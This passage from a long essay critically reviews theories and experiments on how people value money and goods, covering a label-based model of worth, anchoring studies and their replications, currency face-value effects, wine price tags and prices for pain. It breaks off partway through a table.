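Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the general formula hardly restricts what people will do, beyond requiring them to be consistent within a context. To get predictions about money, they add the rule that a larger sum is better than a smaller one. The worth of a sum then follows in three steps:

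1. When a person compares $20 with any other sum she has met, $20 wins if the other sum is smaller and loses if it is larger. The term p(r|x,m,c) therefore becomes 1 or 0.
2. She knows which sum each note stands for, so p(x|m) no longer matters.
3. What remains in the numerator is the weight of all the sums she has met up to $20, and the denominator is the weight of all the sums she has met.

The worth of $20 is therefore the share of sums she has met that are $20 or less. The function that gives this share for each sum is called a cumulative distribution function.

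Its shape depends on which sums people meet. Srivastava and colleagues assume that small sums are more common than large ones, because people have always needed to count scarce necessities, which come in small numbers. They also assume particular curves for the sums within a context and for how contexts differ from one another. Together these produce a Pareto distribution, in which large sums are rare but very large ones are not as rare as in a bell curve. In its simplest form, the worth of a sum m is

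F(m) = m / (m + k)

where half of the sums she has met are below k. If k is $50, then $10 is worth 0.17, $50 is worth 0.50, $100 is worth 0.67 and $200 is worth 0.80. The first $50 adds 0.50 and the second adds only 0.17, so the curve flattens, much as it can in decision by sampling.

One step doesn't work as the paper describes it. Srivastava and colleagues give each context a "wealth rate", described as the average sum a person expects there, so steakhouses have a higher rate than fast-food restaurants. But the calculation yields a Pareto distribution only if the rate is one divided by the average, which would give steakhouses the lower rate. If the averages follow the assumed curve instead, very large sums are rarer than in a Pareto distribution. The worth of money still rises more slowly as sums get larger, so the main idea still holds.

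The new chooser can tell the two gambles apart. If k is $50 and she takes probabilities at face value, a sure $1 is worth 0.020, a 10% chance of $20 is worth 0.029 and a 10% chance of $20,000 is worth 0.100. But no sum can be worth more than 1, so a 10% chance of any prize is worth at most 0.1. She would take a sure $6, worth 0.107, over a 10% chance of a billion dollars. Srivastava and colleagues give small probabilities extra weight when they fit the model to 35 lottery experiments, but even with their typical weights she would prefer a sure $11 to the gamble. Most people would surely take the gamble. The theory can avoid this result only if such an offer changes which sums she compares it with.

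### Does wealth make people more cautious?

Srivastava and colleagues claim that their model explains why people's relative risk aversion increases with wealth. Relative risk aversion measures how cautious people are about gambles for a given proportion of their wealth. They assume that a person's wealth limits the sums she sees, and report that relative risk aversion rose with the limit in simulations with limits of $1,000, $10,000 and $1 million.

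Their formula doesn't support this. Cutting off the distribution at $1,000 removes the larger sums from the denominator, which raises the worth of every smaller sum by the same proportion and so leaves her caution about those sums unchanged. If k is $50, the worth of $50 rises from 0.50 to 0.525 and the worth of $100 rises from 0.67 to 0.70. With or without the limit, $50 is worth three quarters as much as $100, so she takes a sure $50 unless the chance of winning $100 is above 75%.

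In the conference's published reviews of the paper by Srivastava and colleagues, one referee drew the opposite conclusion from the model, that people used to very large amounts, such as traders, should be less averse to risk. This follows from the formula if large sums are more common throughout a trader's experience. When k is raised to $500, $50 is worth 0.091 and $100 is worth 0.167, so a 55% chance of $100 is now enough to beat a sure $50. Srivastava and colleagues did not address the referee's point in their reply.

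The experiments by Stewart, Reimers and Harris agree with the referee, since students who saw mostly large amounts had steeper utility curves at the top of the range. The model could still produce the claimed trend if richer people gambled for larger stakes but otherwise encountered the same sums as everyone else. With k at $50, for example, someone would want a 99.5% chance of $10,000 before giving up a sure $5,000. But richer people presumably also encounter larger sums, and if those sums grow in proportion to the stakes, the formula predicts no change in relative risk aversion.

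### Prices and demand

When a person prices an item, the model estimates which prices go with buying it. The probability for each price is proportional to

p(x|m) × Σ p(m|c) p(c)

The formula's result depends on how familiar the item is at a given price and how common that price is in general. Srivastava and colleagues use the formula to explain three patterns of demand. They show that it produces each pattern if its two parts have suitable shapes, but they don't fit it to sales data.

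Most goods sell less when their price rises. In the model, this happens because high prices are rarer than low ones. If a price of $3 is three times as common as a price of $6, and a shopper has seen a certain coffee equally often at both, she is three times as willing to buy it at $3. What else she could buy with the extra $3 plays no part in the explanation. The explanation works only if prices become rarer as they rise. If hardly anything in a restaurant costs $1, the model implies that a rise from $1 to $10 could make her more willing to buy a meal there.

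Veblen goods are luxuries that people want more when they cost more. The usual explanation is that a high price impresses others. The model instead explains the preference by assuming that people have seen such goods at only a few high prices. Suppose $200 is nine times as common a price as $1,000 overall, but a handbag is 50 times as familiar at $1,000 as at $200. A shopper is then about 5.6 times (50 / 9) as willing to buy it at the higher price.

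Srivastava and colleagues predict that people would hesitate to buy a MacBook for $100 because the price is unfamiliar. They add in a footnote, "You'll think there's something wrong with it." But this is a different explanation, because a person with a stable value for working computers would also hesitate if the price made them suspect a fault. An experiment could separate the two explanations by guaranteeing that the computer works, and if people still hesitate, unfamiliarity itself matters.

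Giffen goods are staples that people buy more of when the price rises. In the textbook example, bread becomes more expensive, and poor families can no longer afford meat, so they eat more bread. The model assumes that people have seen the Giffen good at a wide range of prices, so a price rise reduces its appeal less than a price rise for its substitute reduces the substitute's appeal. If bread and meat both become more expensive, shoppers may switch from meat to bread.

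This explains switching after a general rise in prices, but a good is a Giffen good only if people buy more of it when its price alone rises. In that case, a wide range of familiar prices makes bread lose less appeal, but doesn't make it more appealing. The textbook explanation depends on a limited budget, which the formula doesn't include.

### The referees' other objections

Of the paper's four referees, one called it great and another saw no strong reason to accept it. Some of their objections concern the foundations of the label view.

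One referee did not see how the model improved on decision by sampling. For money, the two are nearly the same, because in both a sum's value is the share of other sums it exceeds. Srivastava and colleagues replied that decision by sampling has no account of how people learn what is normal in each context, and so can't explain why preferences change with the options on offer, the order of experience or a switch to a foreign currency. The difference is real but smaller than this reply suggests, because in decision by sampling people also take some of their comparisons from the options in front of them. The label model adds a rule for which memories those options bring to mind.

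The same referee doubted that small sums are always the most common, since someone buying a car sees $15,000 far more often than $10. Srivastava and colleagues answered that they had chosen steadily falling curves for convenience, and that the theory allows any shape within a context. For sums in general, they cited the evidence collected by Stewart, Chater and Brown, including the bank payments.

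This reply saves the model but makes it harder to test. If car prices cluster around $15,000, the worth of money in that context rises slowly at first, then steeply near $15,000, and then slowly again. A buyer who judged sums this way would be eager to gamble at some amounts and cautious at others. Researchers could test this, but only if they measured the prices people meet in that context before looking at their choices. If they could choose the shape of the value curve afterwards, the model could fit almost any set of choices.

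The referee also asked whether common round numbers should cause odd jumps in value, such as a large one between $100 and $101. According to *When bases clash*, people use round numbers when they don't need to be precise, so these appear in speech and writing much more often than nearby numbers. If 5% of all the sums someone has come across are exactly $100, going from $99 to $100 adds at least 0.05 to a sum's worth, while going from $100 to $101 adds almost nothing. With k at $50, the smooth formula adds less than 0.003 for either step.

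Srivastava and colleagues agreed that round numbers should be more desirable as prices, and cited research showing that stock prices cluster at them. But traders may use round numbers because they are easy to remember and agree on. A better test would be whether people take much greater risks to raise a prize from $99 to $100 than from $100 to $101.

When another referee asked about loss aversion, Srivastava and colleagues said they could explain only the endowment effect. In their account, a buyer states the highest price she remembers accepting, and a seller states the lowest. Suppose someone has bought mugs for $3, $4 and $5 and sold them for $5, $6 and $7. With perfect recall, she would name $5 in both roles. If she forgets the two $5 deals, she offers $4 as a buyer and asks $6 as a seller. Experience should close the gap by making the full range of prices easier to remember.

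That fits the direction of List's results at the sports-card show, where experienced traders were much more willing to swap. But List's visitors exchanged one item for another without naming a price, so forgotten prices can't directly explain their reluctance to swap. The account also assumes that her past purchases and sales already divide at about $5, and the choices of someone who thought a mug was worth $5 would divide there too.

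### Foreign money

Travel to a new country is a natural test of the label view, because the numbers on price tags change while the goods stay much the same. Srivastava and colleagues told the referees that they expected people to spend too little where prices have larger numbers than at home, and too much where the numbers are smaller. The effect should disappear as people learn the new prices.

They derived this from their model, but evidence for it had been published 12 years earlier. In *Effect of Face Value on Product Valuation in Foreign Currencies*, Raghubir and Srivastava (2002) ran four studies with participants from two countries. (This is Joydeep Srivastava, not the Srivastava of the label model.) People underspent in Malaysian ringgits, at 4 to the dollar, and overspent in Bahraini dinars, at 0.4 to the dollar. Time pressure and experience affected the size of the bias.

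The participants did adjust for the exchange rate, but not enough. Later work on tourists suggests how this happens. Raghubir, Vicki Morwitz and Shelle Santana found in six studies, summarised by NYU Stern, that people start from the number on the price tag. An American may balk at 800 yen even though it is only a little over $10. Someone who relied only on the labels she had learned at home would not adjust at all, so people must also do some arithmetic or remember what things usually cost.

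The bias can also go the other way. Wertenbroch, Soman and Chattopadhyay (2007), in *On the Perceived Value of Money*, found that people respond to the number of units between a price and some point of comparison, such as their budget. "You feel more rich if you have more units of currency," Soman said in a news item quoted by Bownds (2007) in *When Lots of Money Makes You Feel Rich*. Soman added that the earlier studies had not taken budgeting into account.

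A visitor with a budget of $100 is considering a $90 jacket in a country where a dollar buys 10 units of the local money. The price of 900 looks like a lot, but so does the 100 she would have left, which would be only 10 in dollars. With k at $50, the larger numbers raise the apparent worth of the price from 0.64 to 0.95, and of what she would have left from 0.17 to 0.67. The label model therefore predicts underspending if she attends to the price and can predict overspending if she attends to what remains, but it has no rule for which number she will use.

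Discounts can have a similar effect. *Discounting in international markets and the face value effect* reports two experiments in which a large enough discount could reverse the usual bias when the product was expensive, but not when it was cheap. A currency with larger numbers makes the price look higher, but also makes the saving look larger.

### Learning new labels

People learn the labels of a new currency from experience. In *Learning the value of a new currency from prices* (2005), 168 students learned what mobile phone calls of different lengths cost in an unfamiliar currency. They learned quickly when the price was proportional to the length of the call, and could then infer the length accurately from the price. They did less well when calls of the same length could have several prices. Real shops are more like this second case, because the same kind of wine can cost very different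 amounts.

The introduction of the euro provided evidence from outside the laboratory. *Money counts* (Grimalda, Ottoboni and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies of it by Stanislas Dehaene and Frederico Marques. Just before the euro was introduced, students estimated prices less precisely in euros than in their own currencies. Afterwards, estimates gradually became more accurate, and the improvement depended on how often people bought the product. If people had simply learned the exchange rate, their estimates should have improved equally for all products.

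This is good evidence that people learn prices one product at a time, as the label view requires. But it does not show that they lack stable values for those products, because a person with a stable value for coffee would also have to learn the new prices before she could tell a good price from a bad one.

Garagnani and Vieider (2025), in *Economic Consequences of Numerical Adaptation*, studied how familiarity with numbers affects how often people make errors in choices between gambles. Everyday prices have much larger numbers in yen than in pounds, so they tested 2,309 people in representative samples from Britain and Japan. They tested another 607 people in Austria and Hungary. Within each country, they also varied the units of the experimental money so that only some people saw numbers in the range they were used to. They concluded that adaptation to familiar numbers has direct economic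 importance.

Garagnani and Vieider interpret this as efficient coding of the numbers people meet most often. The label model makes much the same prediction. If nearly all the sums someone has met are below 100, 5,000 and 6,000 both beat almost everything she remembers, so the model gives them almost equal worth and predicts that she will often confuse them. The results are evidence against the assumption that people read amounts without error, but they don't show whether people have an inner sense of the amounts.

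Both views also imply that experience should affect choices. Frydman and Jin (2025), in *Adaptation Through Experience or Description*, told some participants in advance which amounts to expect and let others learn this from experience. The choices again supported efficient coding, but the advance information had no detectable effect. They suggest that a little experience quickly outweighs what people have been told. A tourist who has memorised the exchange rate may therefore still need a few days of shopping before she stops misjudging prices.

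## Whether arbitrary numbers and price tags set what people will pay

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested whether numbers unrelated to a product affect what people will pay for it. They showed 55 business students six products without giving their retail prices. Each student turned the last two digits of her social security number into a price in dollars and said whether she would buy each product at that price. She then stated the most she would pay for it.

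The students had reason to answer carefully. Chance decided whether the yes-or-no answer or the stated price would count, and the stated prices went through the random-price procedure. Yet students with high digits offered far more than students with low ones:

| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of digits | Average offer, highest fifth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.5 |
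| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 3.0 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 3.2 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 3.2 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 2.3 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 2.2 |

Each fifth contained only about 11 students, so these ratios are imprecise. But students with higher digits tended to offer more for each of the six products (correlations between 0.32 and 0.52).

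The same students ranked similar products sensibly. More than 95% priced the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. That order did not hold across students. Those with the highest digits offered more than twice as much for the average wine as those with the lowest digits offered for the rare one.

### How arbitrary prices can look orderly

Ariely and colleagues call this pattern "coherent arbitrariness" because the general level of a person's prices is arbitrary, but the differences between them make sense.

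In their explanation, a shopper has a range of acceptable prices for a bottle, not an exact value. Suppose her range is $5 to $30 for the average wine and $10 to $50 for the rare one. She would buy the average wine at $3 and refuse it at $40, but her tastes don't determine whether she would buy it at $25. If someone asks, she has to say yes or no, and her answer becomes a precedent. If she accepts the average wine at $25, then to be consistent she must also accept the rare one at that price. The most she says she would pay must then be at least $25 for each wine, and higher for the rare one.

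A shopper who remembered all her choices and stuck to them would never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. An economist could describe her choices with a utility function, although it would partly reflect which question she happened to hear first. Ariely and colleagues cite Gary Becker, who pointed out in 1962 that consumers who picked at random from what they could afford would still buy less of a good when its price rose. A downward-sloping demand curve is therefore weak evidence that people know what a good is worth to them.

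If people mainly keep their answers consistent with one another, they should respond to differences they notice and overlook those they don't. Some older findings fit this. In one survey, one group would pay about as much to clean a single polluted lake in Ontario as another group would pay to clean all the polluted lakes there. Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff asked people to price small and large quantities of ordinary goods such as toilet paper and tuna. The gap between the two prices was 2.5 times as big when the same person priced both quantities as when different people did.

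### Pricing an unpleasant noise

The students may not have known how much they would enjoy a design book, and so may have taken any number as a hint. Ariely and colleagues therefore used a high-pitched noise played over headphones instead. People could hear it before they priced it, and it has no market price to remember.

In the first experiment, 132 people, most of them students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listened to the noise for 30 seconds. The researchers asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others whether they would do so for 50 cents, and did not ask the rest either question. Everyone then stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, pricing each length three times. The random-price procedure determined whether they heard the noise in each round, so people who asked for more heard it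 less often.

People who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average. Those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40, which was not significantly different from the 44 asked for by those who had considered no figure. So the high anchor raised prices, but the low one had no clear effect. All three groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, by similar proportions.

Prices in the three groups did not move closer together over the nine rounds. Hearing the noise repeatedly evidently didn't help people find out what it was worth to them, although Plott's discovered preference hypothesis implies that it should have. The high anchor also led people to hear fewer noises than the low anchor did (2.8 compared with 4.5) and to earn less money ($1.53 compared with $2.16).

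In the next experiment the noises lasted ten times as long and the payments were ten times as large. Ninety students made a price out of the first three digits of their social security numbers, so that 678 became $6.78. Those with lower numbers went on to ask for $3.55 on average, and those with higher numbers asked for $5.76. The order of the noises mattered too:

| | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
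|---|---|---|---|
| Began with the shortest | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Began with the longest | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

Students who began with the shortest noise asked for more money to hear 300 seconds than the others asked to hear 600. Both groups seem to have named a first price without much regard to the length, and then moved up or down from there. This part of the result doesn't depend on whether any students treated their social security numbers as a hint about the price.

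Markets might correct such prices if people learned from each other's bids. To test this, the researchers had 53 students bid against one another in groups of six to eight. The three lowest bidders heard the noise and were paid the fourth-lowest bid. Students who had first considered $1 asked for $1.32 on average to hear 30 seconds of it, while those who had considered 10 cents asked for 38 cents. Bids grew more alike within nearly every group, but groups with different anchors did not converge. Everyone in a group had considered the same anchor, so seeing each other's bids could only reinforce it.

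Another experiment tested whether people treat anchors as information. Forty-four students heard three different noises and considered a different payment for each. Half considered 10 cents, then 50, then 90, and the other half considered the same payments in reverse order. By the third noise everyone had considered all three payments, so students who treated them as three pieces of evidence should have asked for the same amount in either order. Students who started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents for the third noise, while those who started at 10 cents asked for 45. The first payment they considered influenced them more than the latest one, as the explanation from precedent predicts.

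### Prices and rankings

An anchor that changes the most someone will pay for something changes their preferences as well as the number they state, because that price shows how they rank the thing against money. Given a choice between a keyboard and $40, someone who would pay up to $56 for the keyboard would take it, while someone who would pay at most $16 would take the money. If the digits caused that difference, they reversed people's preference between the keyboard and $40.

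The rankings that stayed consistent in these experiments were among goods of one kind, which are easy to rank. People can tell that ten minutes of a noise is worse than five without an inner sense of how bad the noise is. Comparison, or labels learned from past choices, can therefore explain this consistency as easily as inner values can.

Rankings of unlike things are more informative. After pricing the long noises, the 90 students ranked 300 seconds of the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. The anchor made no significant difference to where they put the noise. In the experiment with three anchors, students finished by choosing between 30 seconds of noise and 30 seconds with a finger in a tightened vice. The noise was chosen by 72% of those who had started with the low anchor and 64% of the others, which was not a significant difference either.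 With groups this small, the experiments could have missed a moderate effect. Still, a defender of inner values can reply that people knew how unpleasant the noise was and were unsure only how to express it in dollars.

The last experiment counts against that reply, because it didn't involve money. Ariely and colleagues had 59 people in Berkeley taste a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink and listen to the noise. They asked half the participants whether they would rather drink a medium-sized cup or hear one minute of noise, and asked the other half the same question about three minutes. Everyone then chose between the drink and noises of many lengths. On average, the one-minute group would put up with 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, and the three-minute group would put up with 162. A typical person in the one-minute group would therefore choose the drink over two minutes of noise,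 while a typical person in the three-minute group would choose the noise.

However, the opening question in Berkeley was about the same trade-off that people went on to make, while the students with the vice had answered questions only about money. An anchor seems to affect only the comparison it involves. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people hold a single value for the noise and use it in every choice about it. If the anchor had changed that value, their choices between the noise and everything else should have shifted too.

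Ariely and colleagues note a similar pattern in perception in a footnote. When people can rate loudness with any numbers they like, the numbers vary widely from person to person, but the ratios between one person's ratings are fairly stable. The pattern is more surprising with dollars and minutes, because people know what a dollar buys and most have some idea how long a minute lasts, whereas nobody knows what 100 points of loudness would be.

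### Repeating the experiments

All six experiments came from one team, and doubts about other work by one of its members, Ariely, have made independent repetitions more valuable. In August 2026, *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, by Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, presented evidence of fraud in a 2002 article on procrastination by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. Wertenbroch called the evidence of data tampering convincing and asked the journal to retract the article. In *An Update* (2026), Ariely acknowledged "serious anomalies" in the data but wrote that he could not answer the questions raised from his remaining records. This evidence does not concern the anchoring experiments.

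Close repetitions of the shopping experiment have produced conflicting results. In 2010 Oscar Bergman and his colleagues ran it with 116 undergraduates in Sweden and found significant anchoring for five of six products, though the effects were generally smaller than in the original. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) reports the next repetition, which mostly failed to find anchoring. It used similar goods but had students at the University of California, Los Angeles generate their anchors on a computer. In the experiment on willingness to pay, which had 78 participants, those with the lowest fifth of numbers offered $30.70 for a keyboard and those with the highest fifth offered $28.31. The correlations between anchors and offers were close to zero for all six goods.

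Another 79 students stated the least they would accept for six such goods, and only one, a financial calculator, showed a significant correlation between number and price. Leaving out the explanation of the random-price procedure made little difference in a further group of 79. The researchers also had 108 students price simple lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and found no effect. They still concluded that anchoring is real but small, because in the first selling experiment the students with the highest numbers asked for more on average for every good than those with the lowest.

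Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tried to find out why the results differed. Their 116 students took part either in class or in a laboratory, and got their anchor either from digits of their social security numbers or from a card drawn from a deck numbered 0 to 99. Offers rose by 19 cents for every extra dollar in the anchor, which is near the middle of the range in earlier studies. The effect was about as large with cards as with social security numbers, and the setting made no clear difference. In a second study, 82 students all drew cards, and their offers rose by 23 cents per dollar. The effect appeared whether they thought they were learning about market research or taking part in an experiment.

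Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List, who also ran the sports-card experiment, repeated the noise experiment and found that the high anchor raised prices by about 29%, roughly half the original effect. The difference was not statistically significant, and they reported a failure to replicate. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, objected that the new data were too imprecise to support that conclusion. Nearly half of all the prices were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor could hardly reduce them, and rounding to the nearest 5 cents would hide even large percentage differences. Relative to the spread of people's answers, the new estimate was 0.26, compared with 0.94 in the original, but its margin of error reached 0.64.

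This objection seems right. The repetition's results are consistent with both a sizeable effect and none, so they should lower confidence in the original figure, but they aren't evidence that anchors have no effect. Simonsohn and colleagues also examined five p-values from the 2003 paper. Four were below 0.01 and the fifth was below 0.02. Selective reporting tends to produce p-values just under 0.05, so it is an unlikely explanation of the original results.

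The largest of these experiments took place in Amsterdam, with 316 people. Each received a bottle of wine and rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between 0 and €9.90. An experimenter watched, so the number was clearly random. Participants decided whether to sell the bottle for that price and then stated the least they would accept. Those with high numbers asked for €6.07 on average, and those with low numbers asked for €5.79. This 5% difference was not significant, although the experiment was large enough to detect an effect much smaller than the one in the original study.

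After two rounds of trading, the Amsterdam participants' prices had moved towards those of the people they traded with. The gap between their prices and their group's average fell from €2.06 before the market to €1.64 afterwards. So even a shopper who isn't swayed by a roll of the dice may be unsure enough of her price to change it when she sees what others will pay.

### Does the number have to seem informative?

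The die and the social security number differ most obviously in how random they seem. When Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson used social security numbers as anchors in 1999, 34% of participants in one experiment and 15% in another said the number was informative. Someone who suspects that the experimenter chose the number for a reason may take it as a hint about the going price.

The Amsterdam researchers compared 19 papers in which people priced things for real stakes. The average effect was nearly zero where participants could plainly see that the number was random, and substantial elsewhere. But only two sets of experiments were in the first group, their own and the one from Los Angeles. They put the card experiments by Yoon and colleagues in the second group because the instructions hadn't ruled out a link between the cards and the prices. This is a fair worry about the third of those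 experiments, in which each product had its own deck with numbers based on what earlier participants would pay. It is less convincing where a single deck, numbered 0 to 99, was used for every product. The results from that deck therefore remain the best evidence that a plainly random number can affect the prices people give.

Anchors may also need to fall where people are unsure to have an effect. Yoon and colleagues compared studies and found stronger effects when the high and low anchors were further apart within the range of prices people actually state. The precedent explanation predicts this. A shopper who would pay between $5 and $20 for a box of chocolates rejects it at $60 and at $90 without hesitation, so neither question sets a new precedent for her. But this doesn't explain the difference between the Los Angeles results and those of the card experiments well, since the anchors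 ran from 0 to 99 in both.

Experience might also protect people from anchoring. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* mentions a field experiment in which List, Jonathan Alevy and Craig Landry found no anchoring in what people would pay for peanuts and collectible sports cards. This fits the idea that people know what they're willing to pay for things they often buy, although the students in the original experiment presumably knew what chocolate was like too.

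### Two meta-analyses and a disagreement about incentives

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, the fullest survey of the literature, is a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects. It measures the effect of an anchor as the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor averages, divided by the spread of answers within the groups. The average effect was 0.825. If answers follow a bell curve, this means that a randomly chosen person given a high anchor will answer higher than a randomly chosen person given a low anchor about 72% of the time. The effect remained large after correction for journals' preference for positive results.

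This average is weak evidence about what people will pay for wine, however, because many anchoring experiments test estimates of facts. In one of them, people who first considered whether the Mississippi was longer than 70 miles gave a median estimate of 300 miles, and people who first considered 2,000 miles gave 1,500. Someone who doesn't know the length of a river has good reason to look for hints, and her mistake doesn't show whether she knows what she likes. The effects also varied far more than chance would produce. They were smaller or absent when the anchors were random numbers and when participants had incentives, both of which were true of the shopping experiment.

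In 2021 Lunzheng Li, Zacharias Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides combined 53 studies of willingness to pay and willingness to accept. They found a moderate anchoring effect, and did not find that incentives reduced it.

The two analyses may disagree because incentives have different effects in the two kinds of task. Someone paid for an accurate estimate of a river's length has a reason to search her memory for better evidence than the anchor. The random-price procedure only gives a shopper a reason to state honestly what she would pay, and it doesn't help her arrive at an amount if she has none in mind.

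Comparisons between studies can also mislead, because experimenters who pay for answers may differ in other ways from those who don't, such as being more likely to use plainly random anchors. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* avoids this problem with a preregistered experiment on 1,968 people, in which the researchers varied such features themselves. Incentives had little or no effect. Anchors had less effect when they carried less information about the answer, and people who thought they knew more about the subject were less affected. The experiment first appeared in *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier draft of the large meta-analysis, so the same project found that incentives matter across studies and that they don't matter much when everything else is equal. The experimental result deserves more weight, and the apparent benefit of incentives probably came largely from other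 features of the studies that used them.

On this evidence, a random number probably has only a small effect on the price people typically put on a familiar good, far less than the threefold differences of 2003, and it may have no effect when people watch the dice fall. That weakens the case against stable values but doesn't show that values are stable. The order in which people heard the noises changed their prices by about $2 even without a random number, and a shopper who ignores a die may still follow a number she has some reason to trust.

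### Price tags as evidence of quality

In 2008, Hilke Plassmann and her colleagues published the best-known experiment on the effects of wine price tags. Twenty people lay in a brain scanner and sipped what they believed were five different Cabernet Sauvignons, each identified by its price, but there were only three. The researchers presented a $5 wine as costing either $5 or $45, a $90 wine as costing either $90 or $10, and a $35 wine only at its true price.

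People found the same wine more pleasant when they thought it cost more. Activity also rose in the medial part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain whose activity often tracks how much a person prefers an option. The researchers found no such change in the areas that first process taste. When the same people tasted the wines again without prices about eight weeks later, the difference in their ratings was gone.

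Later tests support the effect on ratings. In 2017 Liane Schmidt, Plassmann and their colleagues gave 30 people a €12 wine labelled as costing €3, €6 or €18, and people again rated it higher when the price was higher. In 2021 Christoph Werner and his colleagues tested the effect outside the scanner, with 140 people at a public event in Basel. Overstating the price of a cheap wine made people enjoy it more, but understating the price of an expensive one did not make them enjoy it less. Neither change affected how intense the wine tasted.

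A taster who sensibly combines a wine's price with its taste will give different ratings to identical wines with different prices. A sip is noisy evidence of quality, and the tasters had no reason to think the prices were false. Suppose that on a scale of 100 a sip suggests a quality of 60, and that the taster expects 80 from a $90 wine and 50 from a $10 wine. If she gives the sip a weight of 0.8 and her expectation a weight of 0.2, she rates the wine 64 at the high price and 58 at the low one. She may still have a stable value for wine of a given quality, although these results are often described as showing that people can't tell what they like. The experimenters misled her about the wine, and she would have been right to revise her opinion if the price had been true.

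She may be wrong to trust prices at all. In 2008 Robin Goldstein and his colleagues reported on more than 6,000 blind tastings, in which ordinary drinkers liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones. So for most people, price seems to be poor evidence of how much they will enjoy a bottle. Someone who relies on it holds a false belief, which tasting wines without looking at the label could correct.

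The activity in the orbitofrontal cortex makes it less likely that the tasters were just saying what they thought was expected of them. But it doesn't show whether they enjoyed the wine more or only judged it to be better, since it could accompany either. If a high price adds to the pleasure itself, as a doctor's reassurance can ease pain, the taster really does enjoy the same wine more at $90 than at $10, and a person with perfectly stable tastes could pay more for it.

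Neither account fully explains the Basel result. A low price should have lowered ratings just as a high price raised them, unless people see a low price as a bargain and a high one as a sign of quality. A more informative experiment would use a die, as in Amsterdam. The taster would roll it herself to decide which of two price tags went on her glass, knowing that the wine was the same either way. If she still preferred the glass with the higher price, she could not be using the price as evidence, and the number would be directly affecting her enjoyment or her judgement.

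## Whether the other options change what a thing is worth

Other options can influence a person's judgement, as anchors and price tags can. Researchers call it a context effect when the options on offer, or ones she saw recently, change what she chooses or the price she puts on something. If she has a stable inner value for each thing, the other options shouldn't change her choice or price unless she learns something from them.

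### Paying to avoid pain

In 2009 Ivo Vlaev, Ben Seymour, Ray Dolan and Nick Chater published an experiment in which people bought relief from electric shocks. Like the noise in Ariely and colleagues' experiments, shocks have no usual price for people to remember. On each trial, participants received 40 or 80 pence and felt one shock. They could then offer any part of the money to avoid fifteen more, in an auction that gave them a reason to offer what relief was worth to them. The shocks came in three strengths, and each block of trials alternated between two of them. (The article reports 34 participants, but its statistics imply 36.)

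Participants paid more to avoid medium shocks when these alternated with mild shocks than with severe ones. They also paid about twice as much when they had 80 pence as when they had 40. The researchers concluded that people do not put a stable monetary value on pain.

The response scale could account for the entire doubling, which otherwise looks like the more damaging result because an extra 40 pence makes nobody noticeably richer. Participants marked their offers on a scale that ended at the sum they had in hand. Someone who used it to rate the pain, and marked a nasty shock three quarters of the way along, would offer 30 pence out of 40 and 60 pence out of 80. The limit on offers may also have contributed, because anyone who valued relief at £1 would have offered everything she had both times.

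Even so, the offers cost real money. A participant who knew that relief was worth 30 pence to her would have marked 30 pence on both scales, so people who used the line to rate the pain probably had no firm figure in mind. The doubling is much stronger evidence that they were unsure how to price relief than that relief became more valuable to them when they had more to spend. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could have people type their offers, or show the 80-pence scale every time and tell them when they could afford only the lower half.

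The length of the scale can't explain why the neighbouring shocks mattered. People may still have spread their marks out to show that one shock was worse than the other, which would put the medium shock high on the line in one block and low in the next. Or the medium shock may actually have felt different. In *The importance of context*, Leknes, Berna and colleagues (2013) gave 16 people moderate pain in two situations. People disliked the pain when it was the worst thing that could happen, but rated the same pain as pleasant when the alternative was intense pain. If severe shocks made medium ones more bearable in this way, participants had good reason to pay less to avoid the medium ones, and the value they placed on comfort may not have changed.

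In a 2012 follow-up, Vlaev and his colleagues tested the effect of other people's prices. Thirty participants bid for relief from two equally painful shocks, one to the arm and one to the leg. They also saw bids supposedly made by others, which the researchers raised or lowered over time for one of the two pains. Participants' bids moved towards the bids they saw. But they remained indifferent between the two pains, even when they had to choose which one to endure for longer.

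If someone pays more to spare her leg than her arm but doesn't mind which of them hurts, her prices don't match her preferences. Similarly, in the noise experiments by Ariely and colleagues, an anchor changed the price people put on a noise without clearly changing how they ranked it among other annoyances. Some participants may also have bid close to the others because they wanted to win, although that is a poor strategy in this kind of auction.

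### A price that tracks pain

Garagnani, Schweinhardt and colleagues (2025) found, in *Improving Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, that the prices people put on pain work surprisingly well as a measure of how strong a painful stimulus was. Wholly arbitrary prices would be useless for this. In three experiments in Zurich, 330 people each felt one painful stimulus and then made a series of choices between 10 Swiss francs with no more pain and a larger sum with the same pain again. Someone who turns down 17.50 francs with pain but accepts 20 puts a price of 10 francs on the pain, the difference between 20 and the painless 10. The researchers carried out one of each participant's choices, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly.

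Participants also rated the pain on three standard scales: a number from 0 to 10, a mark on a plain line, and a mark on a line with labels such as "weak" and "strong". The table shows the average price in each group. A larger effect size means the measure separated the groups better, and a negative one means it put them in the wrong order.

| Experiment | Price, less painful condition | Price, more painful condition | Effect size, prices | Effect sizes, rating scales |
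|---|---|---|---|---|
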